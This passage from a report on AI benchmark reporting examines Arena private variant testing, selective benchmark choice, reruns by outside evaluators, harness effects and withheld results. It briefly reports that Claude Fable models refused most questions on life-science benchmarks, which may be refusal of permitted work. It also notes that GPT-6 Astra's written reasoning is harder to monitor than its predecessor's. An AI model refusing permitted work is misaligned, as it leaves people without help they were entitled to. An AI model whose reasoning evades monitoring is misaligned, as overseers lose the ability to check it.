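Private tests also give companies data. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant in the Arena and 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. A single model from either company took part in up to 34% of battles in a day, while the maximum for Reka was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer them.

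The two sides also argued over open models, which anyone can download. LMArena accused the researchers of putting open models' share of the data at 8.8% when the official figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only models whose makers also publish the training code and data. In the revised paper, these models have 8.9% of the data and other downloadable models have 29.7%. Together that is 38.6%, so the two sides now nearly agree.

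To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of final training data from the Arena. They compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
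| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the gain might not carry over to the real leaderboard. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation describes models in general and could be weaker for models trained on this kind of prompt.

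If the gain does carry over, luck and real differences are harder to separate. A variant that has learned what Arena visitors like would keep its high rating no matter how many new votes came in. That rating would correctly measure visitors' preferences but would be a poor guide to the model's other abilities. Repeated prompts add to the advantage, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

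### What Arena allows now

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets companies test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints". Arena still shares the results only with the company. The company can also withdraw an unreleased model before the test is complete. Once Arena has begun testing a public model, the test can't be stopped and Arena will publish the score.

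Arena has changed how it treats the winning variant. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company behind the model had tested more than ten in parallel. The policy now applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, and the label is "preliminary". This is broader than the promise but vaguer, since the label stays until there are "enough" fresh votes, and the policy does not specify whether the earlier votes still count towards the rating. A model can join the leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes, though Arena says it typically collects more. At 1,000 votes, luck raises the winning variant's score considerably more than in the team's own calculation.

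The researchers also complained that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy, which would not require a limit on variants. Each company would rank its own models, and Arena would correct the ratings whenever the votes produced a different order. Suppose a company enters two identical copies and ranks copy A above copy B. If A also gets the higher rating from the votes, nothing changes. If B does, Arena lowers B's rating to match A's. Either way, the company's best rating is A's, so it gains nothing from the second copy. The proposal covers only models on the public leaderboard, so Arena would have to extend it to private tests to deal with variants like Meta's.

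### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

Just after its private tests, Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, and a model called Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was a more serious problem than the private tests, because the ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that people could not download this version.

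Arena's rule was to publish scores only for public models so that, according to LMArena, people can use them and check the results. The experimental Maverick should not have been listed under that rule. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Arena released more than 2,000 battles for public inspection and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the leaderboard.

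The downloadable version ranked much lower, in 32nd place on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* reports that it ranked behind older competitors, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder advised readers not to give the rank too much weight, because the differences in score were often marginal and some older models ranked above widely used ones.

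Luck is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places. If Meta's 27 variants had been identical and each had received 3,000 votes, picking the best would have added about 13 points to the rating, or four places at the spacing that Hays and colleagues found. The spacing in 2025 may have been different, but visitors clearly liked one version of Maverick more than the other. New votes on the experimental version would not have corrected the leaderboard, because the rating may well have been accurate for that version, which Meta's users didn't get.

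The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't name Meta, but describes a company that tested 27 variants "before making one model public at the second position". This is slightly misleading if it refers to Maverick, because the second-place model was public only on the leaderboard. Arena's current policy requires a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

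Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reported that a Meta executive denied the company had manipulated Llama 4's benchmark scores. Nine months later Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as quoted earlier. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he added that Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined Meta's whole generative AI organisation.

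LeCun was in a position to hear what had happened, but he was not a neutral or direct witness. Shortly before, he had said that he'd had almost no involvement with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also starting a rival company built on a different approach, and he considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. His account covers several benchmarks, so it goes beyond what outsiders could see on the Arena, but the published coverage doesn't say which model produced which score.

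Reporting the best variant on each benchmark separately can raise scores more than choosing one variant for all of them. Heron, the imaginary model, has three variants and eight published benchmarks. If the variants' scores on each benchmark differ independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, picking the variant with the best average and reporting all eight of its scores gives an average gain of 1.2 points over picking a variant at random. Reporting the best of the three scores on each benchmark instead gives an average gain of 3.4 points.

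## Do labs report the benchmarks that flatter their models?

A lab that tests only one variant of a model can still make the model look better by choosing which benchmarks to report. Heron's lab ran twelve benchmarks and published eight. Suppose Heron and a rival model are equally good on average, but Heron's lead varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the lab publishes the eight benchmarks where Heron compares best, Heron will seem to be 2 points ahead on average, and rerunning those eight would only confirm the lead.

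Many researchers think labs report the benchmarks that make their models look good. *GardenBench* (2026), which introduces a daily test of language models, cites other work for the claim that developers often publish their evaluations selectively, but it doesn't measure the effect. That effect is hard to measure because outsiders rarely see the scores that labs leave out.

### What eleven developers highlighted in 2025

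One approach is to count which benchmarks appear in launch announcements. Baack and colleagues picked eleven developers that did well on Chatbot Arena and had models on Stanford's list of notable models. They were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and four Chinese developers (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers went through 139 model releases by hand and recorded every benchmark in each main announcement. They found at least one benchmark in 112 of the releases.

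They left out research papers and model cards (technical documents that describe a model's testing and safety) because they wanted to study how labs advertise to the public. A benchmark missing from their data may still appear in a lab's papers or model cards.

Of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements, 146 (63.2%) were reported by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics contest, which appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. The fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

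This variety makes selection easier. If every lab normally reported the same 20 benchmarks, readers would notice a missing one and suspect a weak score. When most benchmarks appear in only one lab's announcements, readers have no reason to expect any particular one, so a lab can leave it out without raising much suspicion.

But the same pattern can arise without any selection. If two labs each run the same 40 benchmarks and highlight ten at random, they will have 2.5 in common on average, so about 86% of the benchmarks they highlight will appear in only one lab's announcement. If each lab instead flatters its model by highlighting ten benchmarks on which that model beats the other lab's, they will have none in common, so the record is fragmented in both cases.

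The 63.2% also has ordinary explanations. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so other developers had only a few months to adopt some of them. The releases included models that generate images, audio or video, which only some labs make. Developers had also wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models. These make up less than a quarter of the 146, because a few, such as OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified, became popular with other developers.

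Baack and colleagues argue that labs use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices". Their best evidence is how labs describe the tests. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. Others described it as a test of reasoning, and xAI once filed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". This shows that labs fit benchmarks to the story they want to tell, but the data don't include the scores of omitted benchmarks, so they can't show whether labs leave out weak scores.

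Outsiders can sometimes supply those scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which analyses a large collection of public results, found that developer-only reporting was rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%) but more common for general benchmarks (12.5%) and agentic ones (15.1%), which test models on long tasks with tools. Labs also included agentic benchmarks steadily more often in their launch announcements during 2025, so they are moving towards the tests that outsiders check least.

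### Comparing reported and unreported benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested for selection more directly. They estimated each model's capability once from benchmarks that labs report and once from benchmarks they don't. If labs choose flattering benchmarks, the first estimate should be higher. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind paid for the research and is one of the labs examined.

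Comparing the two groups takes a common scale, because a score of 40% may be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

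The researchers searched the blog posts, papers and videos of eight labs and counted a benchmark as reported if any of the labs had ever published a score on it. Unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. They compared the nine reported benchmarks that remained, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, with ten unreported ones, mostly small projects by independent researchers.

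The scale has no natural zero, so one benchmark has to set the zero point for both groups. The paper repeated the comparison with different benchmarks as the reference and averaged the results. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The paper describes this as a sixth of a year of progress, which is consistent with the faster pace it found after spring 2024. At 0.55 units a year, the difference would be slightly over a fifth of a year.

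To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues also split the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each choice of fixed benchmark. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so Ho and colleagues concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence that labs optimise for particular benchmarks or report them strategically.

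### What the test could miss

With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect. The average p-value of 0.22 suggests, very roughly, that a gap would have to reach 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. A test like this would detect a true gap of 0.12 units only about one time in five. Ho and colleagues put the ten best models within about 0.2 units of one another, so a bias too small for the test to detect could still change their order if it helped some labs more than others.

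The definition of a reported benchmark is a bigger problem. Suppose lab A's model scores 70% on a coding benchmark and 60% on an image benchmark, lab B's model scores the reverse, and each lab publishes only its 70%. Both benchmarks count as reported, so both models average 65% on reported benchmarks. If they also average 65% on unreported benchmarks, the test finds no gap, even though each lab has hidden its weaker score and made its model look 5 points better than it is.

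Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves identifying where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Because labs' models have different strengths, the test can't rule out that each lab reports the benchmarks its own models do well on, which is the kind of selection that matters most to someone reading a launch page.

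An advantage shared by every model would also go undetected. In the formula, a score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If all labs trained for GPQA Diamond and gained equally, the fit would give the benchmark a lower difficulty and leave the models' estimated capabilities unchanged.

Finally, a lab may leave out a benchmark, such as a hobbyist's test, because it never ran the test rather than to hide a weak score. The result is best read as evidence against a large bias that affects most labs in the same direction, and it provides little evidence about any one launch.

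### A launch table with losing rows

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows of results, and 27 of them include a model from another company. Astra leads in 21 of those 27, ties in one and loses in five. Two of the five losses are on composite indexes from an outside testing firm.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.0% |
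| Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.7 |
| Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | Claude Opus 5, 68.1 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | Claude Fable 5, 64.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | Claude Fable 5, 53.5% |

A lab that published only wins would have left these rows out. The two FrontierCode losses are especially informative because they are so small. OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to write clean code and says it did not optimise those instructions for the test. Trying a few more wordings might have gained the missing half point.

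The five losses show that OpenAI did not publish only the benchmarks Astra won, but it may have left out other losses. If Astra had been compared with rivals on 33 benchmarks and lost on eleven, and OpenAI had published five of those losses, the table would look the same.

The page's text is more selective than its tables. The introduction calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and gives its scores on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, all 98% or higher, but mentions none of its losses. Chan made the same complaint about launch headlines in 2024.

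The comparison with OpenAI's previous model also looks more one-sided. Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol in all 38 rows that have a score for both. A new model should win most such comparisons, so this could happen without selective reporting. If Astra had improved on 98% of the benchmarks OpenAI could have reported, and the results were independent, it would win all 38 about 46% of the time. If it had improved on 90%, it would do so only about 2% of the time.

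Outside testing suggests that Astra did get worse at some economically valuable work. Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm behind the two indexes, found that Astra scored about 45 rating points below Sol on GDPval-AA v2, which tests such work. On the usual chess-style scale, Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. Artificial Analysis adapted the test from OpenAI's own GDPval dataset, but OpenAI's table has no GDPval row. OpenAI may have seen a similar decline and left it out, or it may not have run the test. It did disclose one decline in the text of the page, that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

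Some of the missing scores for rival models have an explanation. OpenAI says it left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions. Fable 5.1 was also Anthropic's newest model, so it may not have had scores on every test.

OpenAI changed some of its published figures on launch day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Within about three hours, OpenAI lowered Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and Fable 5.1's reported score on FrontierMath Tier 4 from 87.8% to 78%. Both changes made Astra look better, and OpenAI later restored the original figures. OpenAI also raised the reported scores of two Claude models on a health benchmark, and it kept those changes.

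OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, since test settings often change in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious. They pointed out that a lab can rerun tests quickly for better marketing, and that Astra's technical document doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

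*Evaluation Cards* compared 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' entries gave none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' entries gave 16.6% of them on average.

### Dropped and retired benchmarks

Labs also stop reporting benchmarks they used for earlier models. Often this is sensible, as when AIME 2025 replaced AIME 2024 because the contest has new problems every year. They also have good reason to drop tests that have become too easy, but don't do so consistently. OpenAI still listed ARC-AGI-1 for Astra, although all five models with a score got at least 97.5%.

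Faults in a test are also a good reason to retire it, but they seem to have little influence on labs. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam that Baack and colleagues recorded in 2025 came after FutureHouse published its criticism of the answer key. A lab's explanation that it dropped a test because of errors is less convincing if it kept using the test after the errors became known, while its scores were good.

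According to gentic.news, Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that the company was slowly phasing out MRCR, which tests whether a model can find the right passage among several similar ones in a very long text. He said that Anthropic had kept MRCR in Claude's technical document "for scientific honesty", but that the test was expensive to run and its results didn't match how well the model worked in practice.

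Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic published the score while it was losing interest in the test. But a lab can easily find fault with a benchmark after a bad result, so the explanation would be more convincing if it came before the score. OpenAI doesn't share these doubts about its own version of MRCR, and Astra's launch table gives two scores on it, 100% and 96.3%, but none for Claude.

A dropped benchmark is weaker evidence that a lab is hiding a decline if the lab often drops benchmarks for ordinary reasons. Suppose a new model does worse than its predecessor on 10% of benchmarks. The lab retires a fifth of its benchmarks at each launch regardless of the results, then hides half of the remaining declines by dropping those benchmarks too. The new model would have done worse on only a quarter of the dropped benchmarks. If the lab retired only 2% of its benchmarks for ordinary reasons,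 that share would be 74%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's missing score on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to explain by saying that OpenAI had retired the benchmark. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on an unofficial tracker, lists scores with tools that OpenAI reported for two earlier models, 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5 Pro in April. OpenAI was still using the test in September, when it reported 57.2% for Astra, and no model was close to a perfect score.

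The Pro models may have used more computing power per question, which would make the comparison unfair to Astra. OpenAI may also have had no comparable run for Sol. With a score for Sol, readers could have seen whether Astra had improved. Still, OpenAI chose to publish a result that was no better than its models' scores in the spring and almost 8 points behind Anthropic's.

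## Do labs' published scores hold up when outsiders run the test?

Outsiders can't see the scores that a lab left off its launch page, but they can check the published ones by running the same benchmark on the same model. When Epoch AI did this for a simple multiple-choice test, it mostly reproduced the labs' scores. On harder tests, labs and outsiders have reported very different scores for models of the same name, but they often used different settings.

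### What a rerun can reveal

Suppose a lab runs a benchmark ten times and publishes the best score. If an outsider then runs it once with the same settings, each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the outsider's score will be below the published one ten times out of eleven. If the lab had run the benchmark only once and published that score, the outsider's score would be lower half the time.

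One lower rerun is therefore weak evidence of hidden attempts, but a consistent pattern of lower reruns is much stronger evidence. Outsiders who rerun eight published scores are about 120 times as likely to get a lower result every time if each score was the best of ten runs as if each came from a single unselected run.

Reruns can also come out lower even if no lab ran the test more than once. In the earlier example, where labs published only scores of 70% or more, luck raised the published scores by an average of 2.9 points, so reruns would average 2.9 points lower.

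Rerunning a benchmark can't show whether a lab tested unreleased variants or omitted other benchmarks, and the new score still includes any advantage the model gained from seeing the questions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a newer benchmark. A model that had memorised the SWE-bench Verified fixes would do as well in an outsider's test as in its developer's.

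### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with scores from its own runs. For each developer, it used the model that scored highest in those runs. The standard error in the table measures how far chance would typically move Epoch's score.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
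|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No difference was larger than one standard error, even for Llama 4 Maverick, whose experimental version had ranked much higher on Arena than the one people could download. A difference has to be about two standard errors to be statistically significant. Epoch concluded that "systematic over-estimation is rare". It also found no evidence of majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

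These results are stronger evidence against a large bias than against a small one. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed. Of the other seven models, six had published scores above Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If published scores were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, there would be about a 6% chance of at least six of the seven being above. Based on the standard errors, the true average difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 3 points.

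The test of each model separately is even weaker, because it would miss any difference smaller than about 4 to 6 points. A lab that gained two points by publishing its best run would have passed. Part of the standard error comes from which 198 questions happen to be in the benchmark. The labs and Epoch used the same questions, so a test that excluded this source of error might have detected smaller differences.

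Epoch warns that its result may not apply to other benchmarks or to the labs' other models, and that its method would miss any systematic error in its own runs. GPQA Diamond also gives a lab few choices in how to run it, since each item is a question with four possible answers. The benchmark is now too easy to be much use for detecting inflated scores. All six models in OpenAI's September 2026 launch table scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, which leaves little room for inflation.

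An outside score that matches the developer's is also less reassuring if the tester was aiming for a match. Epoch AI says that evaluators who access a model through another company's servers often have to experiment until they can replicate a known score. This is a sensible way to find faults, but evaluators who look for faults only when their score is too low will tend to agree with the developer.

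### The case of o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement between a lab and an outside tester is over OpenAI's o3, a model the company has long since replaced. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, then its strongest reasoning model, had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and got about 10%.

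Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page documenting the original benchmark, lists three possible reasons why OpenAI's score for o3 differed from Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a better harness, it may have let the model use more computing power, or the problems may have been different. OpenAI had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch on a later set of 290.

The change in problems can't explain the whole gap if the later set contained all the earlier problems. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, the released model would have scored only 16% on those.

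Computing power probably explains more of the gap. *Nobody's perfect* quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying on a livestream that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing power spent on each answer. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, so a careful reader could have known that 25% was the top of a range, although the headlines gave only that number.

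The model had changed as well. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested a preview of o3 on its own puzzles in December, and the released version did significantly worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that changes in architecture and training data may be the reason. Epoch's test was therefore not a true rerun, because the model that had earned the 25% was not for sale. The published score could have been accurate for that model but a poor guide to the released one.

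Epoch's own setup may have caused some of the gap. In November 2025 it raised the token limit per problem tenfold because newer models were increasingly running out. Connection errors also lower an outsider's score. When Epoch first tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it counted 21 of the 290 problems as wrong because of these errors. The model scored 10%, so it would probably have solved only about two of them, but a stronger model would have lost more.

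The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, that this became public only when OpenAI announced o3's record, and that Epoch acknowledged it should have been more open. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but a holdout set. This access is not evidence of misuse, but if OpenAI had trained on the problems, Epoch's 10% would have been inflated too, and only a test on the holdout set could have revealed this.

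Readers can learn little about the current benchmark from either the 25% or the 10% figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the benchmark. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest part of the new version.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%, so an outside organisation did confirm OpenAI's headline figure. The two scores differ by 37 points, more than twice the gap for o3, even though ARC Prize measured both.

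A model playing one of the benchmark's games has to work out the rules and the goal by choosing an action, seeing what happens and choosing again, often over a long sequence. What it can remember therefore matters a great deal. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model decides to write. The Provider Adapter, the harness behind the 99.9%, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and a condensed history.

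OpenAI had argued for settings like these in July. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, it complained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI recommended these settings for comparing models because they best match how its products work.

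ARC Prize says one harness shows how models compare when given the same minimal interface, and the other shows how well a model does with its own developer's memory features. It ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
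| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter runs cost between about $17,000 and $23,000 each, and the Standard runs between about $26,000 and $50,000. The high score therefore didn't come from spending more on each answer, whereas o3's apparently did. Customers can get the same benefit because, as TNW points out, the adapter uses documented features available to any developer.

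OpenAI's launch page gives only the 99.9% score for Astra. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". The same table row lists Sol's score as 7.8%, which comes from the Standard harness, so the gap between the models is 92 points. When both models run in the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points. The row also lists 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level.

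ARC Prize put both scores in the first line of its summary. It calls the shared interface the "apples-to-apples comparison" and says it is not claiming that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

The 99.9% is also the highest of six Provider Adapter scores, which average 98.3%, so reporting the best one added 1.6 points. Forlini reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which ARC Prize measured at maximum effort. The 99.9% comes from the run at high effort. OpenAI told her that such adjustments before publication are normal, and its launch page states that scores are "the maximum at any effort". Readers can allow for this selection because OpenAI disclosed the rule and ARC Prize published all six scores.

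### How much room honest settings leave

The harness also matters on ordinary coding tests, which depend less on memory than ARC-AGI-3 does. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Identical runs on that benchmark have a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 2 points, so publishing the best of ten would add only 1 to 3 points. A lab can therefore gain far more by choosing a good harness than by repeating runs.

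It is legitimate to choose a harness that suits the purpose of the test. Epoch recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a paper on a newer coding benchmark from the research organisation Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that CAIS reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's own Codex harness. For its comparisons, however, CAIS uses one simple harness for all models.

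Less visible settings can matter as much. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its model's score on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 points depending on which programming interface the test used. Outsiders often reach open models through hosting companies, some of which cut answers short or return errors. A chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* shows one such model, GLM-4.6, scoring around 80% on GPQA Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others. In that experiment, Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers.

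Limits on task length can also change how big an improvement looks. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 39.0% on a test of recent security flaws and Sol scored 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to a limit of 300 turns and reports that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is seven times Sol's lower score but only about three times its higher one.

Other choices that look suspicious turn out to be harmless. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers. According to Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified*, leaving out those 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Epoch's February 2026 upgrade to its harness, test environments and token limits had a much larger effect, improving scores significantly. Anyone comparing labs' figures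 with Epoch's older ones could have mistaken a weakness in Epoch's setup for inflation by the labs.

Suppose Heron's published score is 4 points higher than an outsider's rerun, and scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the outsider used the lab's harness, the lab publishing the best of ten runs would make a gap of that size about three times as likely as the lab running the test once. If the outsider used a different harness, and such differences shift scores by a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap would be only 1.3 times as likely, so the rerun is almost no evidence of whether the lab left other runs unpublished.

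### Few scores get a second test

Few published scores can be compared with a second party's result. *Evaluation Cards*, which covers about 100,000 results, found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. That figure doesn't show whose scores were too high, and different settings could account for many of the differences.

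*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download and found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Labs reran the competing models under a single setup for eight of the 40 reports, and took some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports for 22.

When one lab copies another's score, the score looks better confirmed than it is. Anthropic and Google both published 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models use a computer. But Google took the number from Anthropic's announcement, as Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, so the two figures come from one measurement. Meta's table listed 68.3% for the same model.

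Labs don't always report lower scores for rivals' models than the rivals do. On AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Marie thinks differences this large probably come from the version of the benchmark, the harness, the tools, the budget or the scoring.

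## When do labs hold back their strongest results?

Outsiders can rerun a benchmark only on models they can use, and a lab's best model is often unavailable to them. The lab may want to keep its methods from rivals, finish safety tests, reduce running costs, or wait for a better time to announce the model. When a lab keeps strong results private, the best AI systems look weaker than they are, which is the opposite of the distortion from hiding weak results.

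### The best public score is a floor

The highest published score on a benchmark can't exceed the highest score that any lab has obtained. If A is the set of all the scores that labs have measured and P is the set they have published, then:

$$\max_{i \in P} s_i \;\le\; \max_{i \in A} s_i$$

A published score can overstate how well a model performs even when the lab is holding back a stronger one. For example, Heron's lab might publish the best of ten runs from one model while keeping a stronger model unannounced.

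| Model | Ability | Score obtained | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 66% | 72% (best of ten runs) | Yes |
| A rival's model | 70% | 69% (single run) | Yes |
| Heron's successor | 80% | 79% (single run) | No |

A buyer who trusts the 72% overrates Heron by 6 points and chooses it over a better model. An official who takes the same 72% as the limit of current AI underestimates the best score by 7 points and the best ability by 8.

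The inequality compares scores rather than abilities. If the successor didn't exist, the published 72% would be higher than the ability of any model in the table. A careful reader therefore corrects the published score for luck before treating it as a lower bound.

The gap between the best published score and the best score achieved depends on which labs withhold results. In the earlier example of five systems, each expected to score 60%, the top score averages about 66%. If the lab with the top score keeps it private, the best published score is the second-highest, which averages 62.5%.

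The gap was much larger at the 2025 IMO. The best public model MathArena tested earned about 32% of the marks, while the private models from OpenAI and Google earned 83%. Some of that difference may have come from more computing power and better elicitation, but anyone who treated public models as the frontier that week would have badly underestimated what the best models could do.

### Results from models that nobody else could use

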